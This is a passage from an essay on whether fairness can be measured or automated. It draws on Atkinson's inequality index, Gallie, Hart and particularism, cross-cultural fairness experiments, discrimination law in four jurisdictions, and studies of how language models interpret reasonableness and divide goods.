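e = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n]^(1/(1−ε))

where ε is the judge's aversion to inequality. (When ε is exactly 1, e is the geometric mean.) A judge with an ε of zero cares only about the total, and A is then always zero. A higher ε gives more weight to the lowest incomes.

Suppose two small firms, Ash and Birch, each pay their three workers a total of £40,000. Ash pays them £6,000, £17,000 and £17,000, and Birch pays them £8,000, £8,000 and £24,000. If ε is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the incomes and squares the result. For Ash this gives an e of about £12,710, which is 4.7% below the average of £13,333, so the index is 0.047.

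| | Ash (6, 17, 17) | Birch (8, 8, 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| Index when ε = 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.071 |
| Index when ε = 3 | 0.303 | 0.285 |

Birch is more unequal when ε is 0.5, mainly because one worker earns three times as much as each of the others. When ε is 3, Ash is more unequal, because its lowest-paid worker earns 6 and nobody at Birch earns less than 8. The ranking reverses when ε is a little above 2.5. Both calculations are correct, and no further information about the wages would show which firm is really more unequal.

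Few people have an opinion about ε, but Atkinson found a way to ask them. Money is carried in a leaky bucket from one person to another who has half the income, and the question is how much leakage they would accept. A judge with an ε of 0.5 would accept losing up to 29 cents of each dollar, and a judge with an ε of 3 would accept losing about 87 cents. A constructivist could instead ask which firm somebody would rather join without knowing which of the three wages they would get. ε would then represent their dislike of risk, and Atkinson adapted his formula from economists' work on risk.

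The Gini index, which is far more common in official statistics, is about 0.18 for Ash and 0.27 for Birch. Creedy points out that it also contains a value judgment, because it weights people's incomes by their rank, with the poorest person counting most. Reports that quote the index hardly ever mention this, and it can look more objective because it has no ε to adjust.

Even Atkinson's index makes only some of its value judgments explicit. It counts any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one as an improvement if their order stays the same, even when the richest person in a country gives money to the second richest. It also measures only income. If the worker on 6 at Ash is a student living with her parents and one of those on 8 at Birch has to pay for a carer, their claims in Broome's sense may be very different. A better index could include needs, but somebody would have to decide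 how much each need counts.

### Whether the disagreement could end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disagreements cannot be resolved by any argument, even though each side has respectable arguments and evidence. The disagreement about these settings may be one of them, or it may persist only because nobody has yet found the right argument.

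Gallie imagined a game like skittles in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points and no referee. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy and another for swerve. Supporters of each team call it the true champion and try to win over the others. He proposed five conditions for a concept to be contested in this way:

1. The concept praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
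3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
4. New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

Social justice was one of Gallie's examples. He thought people describe it mainly as either individuals getting what they merit, or people cooperating to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and sharing them among all who cooperate. He found both ideas in the Gospels. In the parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who have made his money grow. In the parable of the vineyard, labourers who worked for one hour get the same wage as those who worked all day. Parents also teach both, sometimes encouraging a child to show what she can do and sometimes to pitch in for the family.

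Gallie considered the objection that people in such disputes are just confused. They may be using one word for two different things, in which case they could stop arguing by using two words. A machine could then measure merit and shared provision separately. Gallie answered by adding two more conditions: everyone traces the concept back to an example whose authority they all accept, and competition between the rival uses plausibly helps to develop what was good in that example. His answer works well for democracy, since many movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution, but it is less convincing for fairness, which has no obvious founding example.

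The people in these disputes usually have to make one decision together. Separate measures of equality and need would clearly describe a dispute over whether a council should divide a benefit budget equally or by need. But the council has only one budget, so it would still have to choose how to divide it.

Realists have a better reply to Gallie, which is that one side of an endless argument may be right but unable to convince the other. Gallie noted that scientists eventually settle most of their disputes because they share general methods for choosing between theories, and that nothing similar exists for contested concepts. This shows that nobody can prove which side is right, but it doesn't follow that neither is. A fairness meter could therefore be correct about a contested case, but its makers couldn't prove it to people who disagreed.

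Gallie still saw a point in arguing. He wrote partly against philosophers he called "attitude-moralists", who held that the only significant content in a moral dispute is its testable facts. He replied that people can also come to see that something realises a value they already hold. For example, a voter might oppose the allowance for babies because she thinks benefits should reward effort. She might then read about the daily physiotherapy that Alfie's parents have to fit in, recognise it as hard work, and change her mind. That would be reasonable even if the same facts did not move someone else. A machine that explained its scores could help people argue in this way, whether or not the scores were right.

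### What someone has to settle before measuring

A council has to pay benefits even while philosophers disagree about what fairness is. It can still measure fairness in a limited sense if someone first decides six things. Amsterdam's project shows why each one matters.

1. Who is being compared. Hans de Zwart's warning about migrant women concerned this choice.
2. In what good. The city looked at freedom from wrongful investigation. It could have looked at the money people received, or at the burden of having a computer score them at all.
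3. By which relevant features. The city had to choose the facts that its model could use, and also to judge which applications had deserved investigation.
4. Under which rule. The city chose an equal false positive share. For a budget, the rule might be proportional division or equal awards, and for incomes it would include a value of ε.
5. With what tolerance. The city found the bias in its live pilot too great to justify, but some gap is almost inevitable in any sample of applicants. Somebody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.
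6. On whose authority. City officials chose the measure, but the Participation Council would have made a different choice from the start. Measuring the model more accurately could not show which of them was entitled to decide.

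## Whether a fairness standard can be fully written down

Suppose a warehouse company and its union have settled all six matters for an attendance policy. They write a rule that gives a final warning to anyone who misses more than five shifts in three months without booking leave. Marta missed seven because the aunt who brought her up died suddenly in another country and she flew out to arrange the funeral. Danny also missed seven because he kept oversleeping. A program that applied the rule would warn them both. Most people, probably including those who drafted the rule, would think the warning unfair to Marta.

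The drafters could add an exception for funerals, but they may never be able to add enough exceptions for a machine to decide every case fairly just by following the text.

### The case against codification

Aristotle thought no written law could fully specify what is fair. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10), he observed that all law is general, and that on some matters no general statement is always correct. He attributed this to the variety of human affairs, not to a fault in the law or the lawmaker. When a law gives the wrong result in a case the lawmaker did not foresee, a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. An equitable manager would ask what the company and the union would have said about Marta, and cancel the warning.

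The *Rhetoric* adds a more practical reason. A law against wounding people with iron would apply to a man who hit someone while wearing a ring, but lawmakers would not live long enough to list every size and kind of iron object. This reason applies less to a machine, which could work through millions of cases before a law took effect.

Hart's argument applies however fast anyone can draft. His most famous example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture, the possibility that any general term will meet cases that its drafters did not foresee and that it does not settle. In *The Concept of Law*, he explained that drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are partly unsettled too. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet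 have not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's fun with a toy car, and they don't have to decide until the case arises.

Suppose the company excuses absences after the death of a "close relative". The drafters did not have to decide whether closeness depends on blood or on who brought you up, so the text does not settle Marta's case. Hart thought somebody then has to choose. He also thought most cases fall within a rule's clear core, as Danny's does.

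In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell made the stronger claim that however carefully people write down their view of what is right, applying the code mechanically will strike them as wrong in some cases. They need not have changed their minds, he argued, because no formula had captured their view. If the company extends the exception to anyone who brought the worker up, a man might use it to fly home after the death of a stepfather he hated, skip the funeral and sell the house. A fair-minded manager could treat him differently from Marta without having a rule that would also decide the next ten cases.

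Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, denies that morality depends on principles. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. Giving early notice of an absence normally counts in a worker's favour. But if Marta had asked, two weeks before her aunt's sudden death, for the week off to attend the funeral, the early notice would count heavily against her. A scoring system that gave every worker credit for early notice would get this case wrong.

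### Replies in defence of principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that reasons can change with context while principles still govern how they change. One possible principle is that giving someone pleasure is a reason to act unless the pleasure is sadistic. The company could likewise give credit for early notice unless the notice shows that the worker lied about the cause. McKeever and Ridge also argue that we often know what is right in a particular case, which would be hard to explain if there were no limit to the facts that could overturn our judgment. Dancy can answer that a competent person notices such facts when they appear, without needing a list of them.

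Brad Hooker thinks that some considerations count the same way in every case, and that people have reason to distrust a committed particularist, who treats a promise as binding only if it seems to matter in the case at hand. This argument applies more strongly to an employer than to a friend. Marta, for example, had to decide whether to board a plane, and a manager's good judgment two weeks later would not have helped her plan.

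These replies may well succeed as a defence of moral principles, but they don't show that fairness can supply what a traditional program needs, which is a norm that is both precise and free of exceptions. Suppose it is true without exception that nobody should be punished for an absence they could not reasonably avoid. This principle protects Marta and not Danny, but somebody still has to judge which absences were reasonably avoidable. Replacing "reasonably" with a number of shifts or a list of relatives makes the principle precise but brings back the exceptions.

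### Instructions written by machines

In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2015) propose that lawmakers state a vague goal and that a system with enough data turn it into "micro-directives", each a precise instruction for one person in one situation. Instead of a fixed speed limit or an order to drive reasonably, a driver would see the right speed for that road in that weather. They expect this to combine the clarity of a rule with the flexibility of a standard.

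Marta would ask the company's system before booking her flight and learn that she could take six shifts off without a warning if she sent the death certificate. This is better than the original rule or a manager's decision afterwards. It also largely answers Aristotle's worry about the length of the list, since the system needs instructions only for the cases that arise.

It does not answer Hart's point about unsettled aims. To arrive at six shifts, the system needs to know how much a worker's mourning matters compared with late deliveries and the extra work for colleagues who cover for her. If the company has not decided this, the designers have to, or the system will learn an answer from managers' past decisions, along with any errors those decisions share.

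A stream of precise instructions may also stop people from thinking. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some vagueness in the law keeps people alert to what a situation requires. Her evidence is that streets with fewer markings and signals can have slower traffic and fewer accidents, because drivers have to watch one another. Similarly, a manager who only passed on the number six would have no reason to ask Marta how she was.

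### Standards that a model learns from examples

People usually learn the words "fair" and "reasonable" by hearing others use them, rather than from a definition, and then apply them to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this fact against particularism, arguing that anyone who can learn a word from a limited number of examples must have picked up a pattern. McDowell could accept this and add that nobody can state the pattern without using the word itself.

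A language model also learns from examples, so the company could replace its rule with an instruction to warn people whose absences were unreasonable. The model could then consider Marta's letter about her aunt. In one sense, the standard would exist in full as the model's billions of numbers, but nobody could read it.

Some evidence suggests that models use such words much as people do. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published studies of ordinary people's judgments with language models, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. When the models judged whether someone had been careless, they gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits. The human subjects had done the same, although textbooks teach the opposite. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 people who took part in a 2020 survey about the meaning of "vehicle",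 the word in Hart's example. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones. However, the survey was old enough that the model may have seen its results in training.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with about 250 people on 25 questions about reasonable quantities, such as how many days the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. Each model answered every question twenty times. The paper concluded that the models tracked people's judgments fairly well but usually varied much less. On the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, a typical person's answer was $75 away from the middle answer, while at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50. The models nearly always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The paper describes this as treating a legal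 standard like a rule.

The models' answers may have come from actual rules. Several American states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The models' median answer for detaining immigrants was 90 days, which is also the period that federal law normally allows for deporting someone after a final order. People's median answer was 10 days. That ninefold difference in how long someone may be locked up seems very large, though the paper reports that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from people's. The models also allowed employers to ban former staff from working for competitors for 12 months, twice as long as people did. If a company's model leans the same way on absences, it might treat Marta worse than her neighbours would.

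She could not learn this from the policy, because the words "unreasonable absence" would be the same whichever model applied them. A manager's idea of what is reasonable is hidden too, but she can question him, and he knows his colleagues and the union may ask him to defend his answer. She could also ask the model in advance, as Casey and Niblett would like, but this helps only if it gives the same answer when it decides her case.

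Older models often failed that test. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes, each of which depended on the ordinary meaning of a word. They asked about each dispute in nine wordings, such as "is John covered?", "is John not covered?" and "do you agree that John is covered?". All nine wordings led to the same decision in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. That figure exaggerates the problem, because one wording asks whether the model disagrees that John is not covered, which would confuse most people. But without the four most troublesome wordings, the decisions still matched in only a third of the disputes.

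More than 1,300 people had already judged the same disputes. GPT-4, the best of the models, predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, even with its cut-off chosen in hindsight. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. One dispute concerned Belinda, a sculptor whose policy covered a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She filled her bath with paint, the bath cracked and the paint ruined her walls. GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

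GPT-4 is an old model, and Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond reading text, because some judges had argued that the amount of text qualified models for the job. They report that a 2026 follow-up found that GPT-5's answers changed fairly little when questions were reworded, provided it reasoned before answering, but still did not closely match people's answers. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), distinguish a reliability gap, where a model's answers vary, from an epistemic gap, where nobody has shown that the answers measure what ordinary people mean. The reliability gap seems to be closing faster than the epistemic gap as models improve.

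### One reading where several are reasonable

Even if a model matched the majority's reading perfectly, its answer could hide other reasonable readings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. In an American federal appeals case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's garden, and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT what the word ordinarily means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues question whether there is a single right answer, whereas critics mostly doubt that a chatbot knows it. A judge would normally set out the competing definitions and give reasons for choosing between them, and a later court could reject those reasons.

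Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the same problem with words closer to fairness. When people ask models for "unbiased" answers, the models consistently ignore differences between groups, even though some reasonable views of fairness require taking those differences into account. In another study they describe, several models judged the same scenarios by a principle about benefiting humanity and disagreed on 85% of them. The researchers would keep this disagreement visible rather than tighten the wording to remove it, because it shows where reasonable people differ, as Gallie thought they always would about social justice.

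People also settle on one reading all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that models do so for far more people at once, that users tend to accept the answer as final, and that no named person has to defend it. The last two points depend on how an office uses the model. If a manager signs every warning and has to explain it, people can challenge the model's reading, provided the manager has actually thought about it.

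Some recent models can partly adopt a minority's way of reading the law when it is described to them, but they seldom reach the minority's conclusions without that prompt. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts of 110 cases that had divided the US Supreme Court. With no further guidance, the models agreed with the majority 91% of the time, perhaps partly because they had memorized the decisions. The researchers then described a justice's legal philosophy, without naming the justice, and asked how that justice would decide. The models correctly predicted 41% of the dissenters' answers, up from 9%.

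### Sending the open cases to people

The company might use the model to decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a manager. This would fit Hart's view that rules have a clear core and uncertain edges, if the model could distinguish the clear cases from the uncertain ones.

The simplest way to test whether a model can recognize an unclear legal text is to ask it. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous, and its answer differed from the court's in four. Eight cases is a very small sample, and judges themselves disagree about how unclear a text must be to count as ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues got more encouraging results when they had newer models label the philosophy behind judges' opinions. The models chose "hard to say" more often on questions that divided three legally trained readers. Labelling opinions is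 a different task from deciding cases, but this suggests that models can detect some of the disagreement among readers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another method, proposed for online moderation, in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the post goes to the people who write the policy, who may decide to revise it.

Sending disputes to a person when a model's answers vary works only if the answers vary in the cases that are open to question. If an insurer had used GPT-4 with all nine of Purushothama and colleagues' wordings and required a unanimous answer, it would have sent 133 of the 138 disputes to a person. Allowing one differing answer would have reduced this to 70, and many of those would have reflected confusing questions rather than uncertain meanings. A more consistent model can miss cases that a person should review.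 GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 100 runs under the South Dakota standard, which may allow two answers, so repeated runs would not have flagged the case. Comparing models from different companies would help when they disagree, but it would not have shown that 24 hours' notice was open to question.

Missing an open case does more harm than flagging a clear one. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 absence cases are open, and the system flags 80% of those along with 10% of the clear ones. Managers would then see 170 cases instead of 1,000. The 90 unnecessary referrals would waste some of their time, but 20 people with arguable cases would get a decision that looked routine. The company should therefore set the system to flag too many cases. It should also let workers ask for a manager themselves, because no method of rereading Marta's record would reveal the funeral if the record contained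 only the words "absent, seven shifts".

Managers would also be most likely to disagree about the flagged cases, so the system would improve consistency least where the company most needs it. One remedy is to treat the managers' decisions as precedents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model could compare a new case with a collection of decided examples instead of applying an abstract definition. If the managers excused Marta and published their reasons, the model could excuse the next worker who had lost the aunt who raised her. It would still need to send the managers the first case in which a worker had lost a foster brother.

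## How cultures and legal systems differ over fairness

A model trained on the company's decisions about Marta would learn what those managers think is fair. Managers in another country might judge the same absences differently, and the law there might require them to. Experiments and court cases show how large these differences are.

### What people accept in experiments

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and a second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer could offer almost nothing. In *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among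 the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

Refusals also varied. The Machiguenga turned down only one of 21 offers, although many were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half the money, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it. But no society behaved purely selfishly. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) points out that behaviour depended on how much a society traded in markets and how much its members gained by cooperating, and that the players' individual characteristics did not predict it.

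Peter Blake and colleagues found a similar mixture in children in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015). They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or refuse it, in which case neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven countries refused divisions that gave them one sweet and their partner four. Older children also refused to take four sweets when their partner got one, but only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. Envy could explain the reaction that all seven societies shared. Giving up an advantage looks more like a commitment to fairness, and it was less common.

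*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of adults, tested when more than 65,000 people in 60 countries think an unequal result is fair. Each participant decided whether to redistribute a $6 bonus that had gone to one of two real workers who had done the same online job. They could leave the money alone, change the split to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. Some participants were told that a lottery had chosen the winner, and others that the winner had done more work. A third group was also told about a lottery, but half of any money they moved was lost.

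The researchers measured the inequality that people left in place on a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker kept everything). In slides from 2020, they reported that inequality was 0.26 higher when the winner had earned the bonus than when a lottery had decided, as if one person in four had switched from an equal split to leaving one worker with nothing. Adding a cost for moving money raised inequality by only 0.05. Worldwide, people cared much more about why one worker had more than about how much money redistribution would waste.

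Countries disagreed most about inequality caused by luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in place after a lottery, and Chinese people left the most. The difference between luck and merit mattered most to Canadians and Australians and least to Indians and Chinese people. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, which announced the study's publication in September 2026, reports that the merit-based view is found mainly in democratic countries that are richer, more equal and more individualistic.

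These views are precise enough to write as formulas. Suppose Ada weaves 30 baskets and Ben weaves 10. By chance, Ada's sell for £1 each and Ben's for £5, so they earn £80 between them.

| View | Ada's share of the total | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: neither luck nor work justifies inequality | Half | £40 | £40 |
| Meritocratic: only work does | Her baskets ÷ all baskets | £60 | £20 |
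| Libertarian: both do | Her earnings ÷ all earnings | £30 | £50 |

As with the rules for dividing an estate, someone has to choose a formula before a computer can apply it. The computer would also need facts that are rarely available outside an experiment, because nobody knows how much of a real salary is due to luck. Almås and colleagues found that people around the world tend to think luck contributes more to inequality than merit does. Two meritocrats with the same idea of fairness could still support opposite tax policies if they disagreed about how much luck matters.

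The Chinese result may also reflect a reluctance to change any division, whether or not people think it is fair. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) ran a similar experiment with students at elite universities in China and France and varied the starting split. The Chinese students left the money alone more often than the French students, even when the split was already fairly equal. Elite students are a narrow sample, but the worldwide data also fit this explanation, since China was near the top for accepted inequality under both luck and merit. A designer who set a machine to accept inequality caused by luck for Chinese users might have mistaken reluctance to act for a moral view.

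A single setting for each country would also hide the disagreement within it. Almås and colleagues found that the United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. In Norway, 15-year-olds from poorer and less educated families were more likely than their peers to divide money equally. *Great Plains, Few Peaks* (Bechert and Osberg, 2026), a study of beliefs about fair pay, likewise describes egalitarian majorities and inegalitarian minorities within countries.

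### One hiring test under four legal systems

Laws are more definite than surveys about what is fair, but they also conflict with one another. Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to a company and take the same written test, marked by computer. Sixty people from group A pass, and thirty from group B do. The company has applied its test consistently, but whether it has broken the law depends on where it is.

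In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers this case in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race or another protected trait. It generally requires proof of intent, so this claim fails if the company chose the test in good faith. Disparate impact requires no intent. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) and a 1991 amendment, the rejected applicants can rely on the unequal pass rates, and the company then has to show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, the applicants can win if they identify an alternative that would serve the company's needs with a smaller gap and the company refuses to adopt it. Federal guidelines generally treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and in this case it is half.

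The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so group B's applicants can still sue, but they have to find and pay for their own lawyers and statisticians.

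European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. An employer can seldom justify direct discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because of their ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a "particular disadvantage", unless the employer can justify the practice under a proportionality test, by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court might accept that the company needs staff who read well but find that a shorter test would identify them with less harm to group B. The EU directives have no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline.

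India's constitution lets the state address unequal results by reserving posts. The central government reserves 15% of the jobs it fills by open national competition for Scheduled Castes, communities listed under the constitution because of their history of exclusion. If group B is one of these communities, its candidates compete for those posts only with other Scheduled Caste candidates, so the mark they need may be lower than the general one. In *State of Kerala v. N. M. Thomas* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that gave clerks from Scheduled Castes and Tribes extra time to pass promotion tests, treating it as a way to achieve equality rather than an exception to it. These reservations generally don't bind private employers. The court recognised indirect discrimination in 2021, in a case about women in the army, but India has no general statute like Title VII that would let group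 B challenge a private company's test.

South Africa's constitution forbids unfair discrimination, direct or indirect, and permits measures to advance people disadvantaged by past discrimination. Its courts call the aim substantive equality, so they consider a practice's actual effects in light of the country's history. The Employment Equity Act prohibits psychological tests and similar assessments unless they are scientifically valid and reliable, can be applied fairly to everyone and are not biased against any group. The company would therefore need evidence that its test meets these conditions before using it. Larger employers must also work towards numerical goals for under-represented groups, although the Act does not allow quotas.

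The four systems differ most clearly over whether the company could simply lower the pass mark for group B.

| | Could an employer use a lower pass mark for group B? |
|---|---|
| United States | No. The 1991 amendment forbids different cut-offs by race. |
| European Union | Probably not. In cases about sex, the Court of Justice has allowed preferences between equally qualified candidates but not automatic preference for a less qualified one. |
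| India | In effect yes, for reserved government posts. |
| South Africa | Perhaps, as part of an affirmative action plan that stops short of a quota. |

All four forbid a public employer to use the test as a pretext for excluding group B. Beyond that they differ, so a hiring system with the same settings everywhere would break the law somewhere or leave out a remedy that a country has chosen. A multinational company could set its software differently for each country, and the software could apply each setting consistently. However, the right setting for the European Union is unclear.

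### A measure for European courts

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that EU discrimination law is too contextual to turn into code. Judges decide case by case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts. In the hiring case, they could compare group B with all applicants, with qualified applicants, or with everyone in the region who might have applied, and each comparison could produce a different gap. Legislators deliberately left these questions open so that the law could work in countries with different histories, and Wachter and colleagues think this flexibility is an advantage.

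It also lets a company that designs its own software choose the fairness statistic that makes the software look best. The people the company rejects may never suspect discrimination, because an algorithm seldom gives the warning signs that a hostile interviewer does. An applicant from group B would see only her own result, yet the law expects her to notice the problem and bring a claim.

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that courts receive the same basic statistics in every case and remain free to interpret them. Their measure is conditional demographic disparity. It starts by comparing a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones:

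disparity = (group B's share of rejections) − (group B's share of acceptances)

In the hiring case, 70 of the 110 rejected applicants and 30 of the 90 successful ones belong to group B. The disparity is 64% minus 33%, or about 0.30. "Conditional" means repeating the calculation among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the job they applied for. One way to combine the results, which Amazon uses in its software for detecting bias, is an average weighted by the number of applicants:

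conditional disparity = Σ (nᵣ / n) × disparityᵣ

where nᵣ is the number of applicants in category r and n is the total.

Suppose the company was hiring call-centre staff and accountants and set a higher pass mark for the accountants.

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Group B's share of rejections | Group B's share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
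| Accounts | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 64% | 33% |

Both groups passed at the same rate for each job, 70% for the call centre and 20% for accounts, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most of group B applied for the accounts job, which was harder to get.

Whether this clears the company depends on why they did. If the accountants' pass mark was higher than the work required, the test still kept out people from group B for no good reason. If the company had advertised the call-centre jobs only in group A's neighbourhoods, separating the two jobs would hide the discrimination. If a company could control for any factor it chose, including experience that earlier employers had denied to group B, it could make almost any disparity disappear. The measure gives judges a common starting point, but they still have to decide which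 differences between applicants are legitimate, as Wachter and colleagues intended.

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) divides fairness metrics by how they treat existing inequality. A system that reproduces its training labels perfectly will always satisfy a bias-preserving metric. Equalised odds is an example, because a system that makes no errors has equal error rates. If the labels are past managers' ratings and those managers underrated group B, a model that copies the ratings satisfies equalised odds and continues the unfairness. The same model could fail a bias-transforming metric, such as demographic parity or conditional demographic disparity, which does not depend on the labels being fair.

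Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics because they read EU law as aiming to "level the playing field" as well as to stop new discrimination. They say companies that use other metrics to make decisions about people may have to justify the results, but they don't call those metrics illegal. Their reading is persuasive, but it can't guide companies everywhere. An American employer that equalised its results by using different cut-offs for each race would break Title VII. Employers also need a chance to defend unequal results, because even perfectly accurate decisions can fail demographic parity. EU law's proportionality test gives them that chance.

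### The view a language model takes when nobody specifies one

A company could avoid choosing a metric by asking a language model to be fair, but the model's answer would still have to favour some view of fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example that distinguishes four such views. In a version with invented people, Nadia values a bicycle at 45, a guitar at 20 and a laptop at 35, while Tom values them at 35, 40 and 25.

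| Aim | Nadia gets | Tom gets | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal benefit | Laptop | Bicycle | 35 and 35 |
| No envy | Bicycle | Guitar | 45 and 40 |
| Best result for the worse-off person | Bicycle | Guitar and laptop | 45 and 65 |
| Highest total | Bicycle and laptop | Guitar | 80 and 40 |

The first two divisions leave one item unused. The third gives the worse-off person as much as any division could, but Nadia would still rather have Tom's share, which is worth 55 to her.

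Hosseini and Khanna gave ten problems of this kind to four models from 2024, asked for the fairest division 100 times each, and compared the results with people's answers. People often chose the division that made the benefits most equal. The models rarely did so unless that division was also free of envy. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions instead of working one out, they consistently picked the most equal one. So their earlier answers may have reflected difficulty in finding equal divisions more than a different idea of fairness.

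More recently, *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) reports that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to increase the total benefit rather than spread it equally. Models followed a particular criterion best when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness", because otherwise they mixed the criterion with their default interpretations of fairness.

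In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items, and to answer the same questions as 150 human participants. In one question, the pirate valued the whole treasure at $236 and their own share at $73, which is more than a quarter. The models were much more likely than people to approve of divisions in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. People sometimes agreed to a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, while the models almost never did.

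The models gave the same answer as the person they were matched with only 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, agreed 61% of the time, less often than Phi-4, a small model. No model could have reached 100%, because people who saw the same question sometimes disagreed. The wording of the question also affected which standard the models applied. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the models whose reasoning they examined tended to compare it with a quarter of the total or check for envy. When asked whether the pirate wanted to swap, these models mostly looked for the largest payoff.

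In the dictator game, one player decides how to split money and the other has no say. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did. As the second player in the ultimatum game, GPT accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 simulations, as someone who cared only about money would. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that models often strongly preferred fair splits in the dictator game, but that their choices changed significantly with the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

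The same kind of system may maximise the total, avoid envy or give money away, depending on its role and on how someone words the question, so these results do not show one default view of fairness. Two offices could therefore use the same model with slightly different instructions and apply different standards without knowing it.

Changing the language of the prompt has a less certain effect. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played the ultimatum game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. Under one version of the instructions, the second player's payoff in Gujarati differed significantly from the payoffs in English and Hindi, but the first player's payoff did not differ significantly between any two languages. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* describes a study that found broader cultural differences between one model's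 answers in Chinese and in English, but the study did not test how the model divides things. Language can evidently change a model's behaviour, but these results do not show that a model adopts Indian views of fairness when someone writes to it in Hindi.

A model that gives the same answer in every language could still favour one culture. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) asks whether a model trained on many people's writing could offer a "view from everywhere", comparable to the view of Rawls's imagined choosers, who do not know their own place in society. But Neuman warns that a model that always appeals to rights, inclusion and reducing harm may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism or the professional norms of modern institutions. Those values may be defensible, but calling them neutral would favour them over other cultures' values without an argument.

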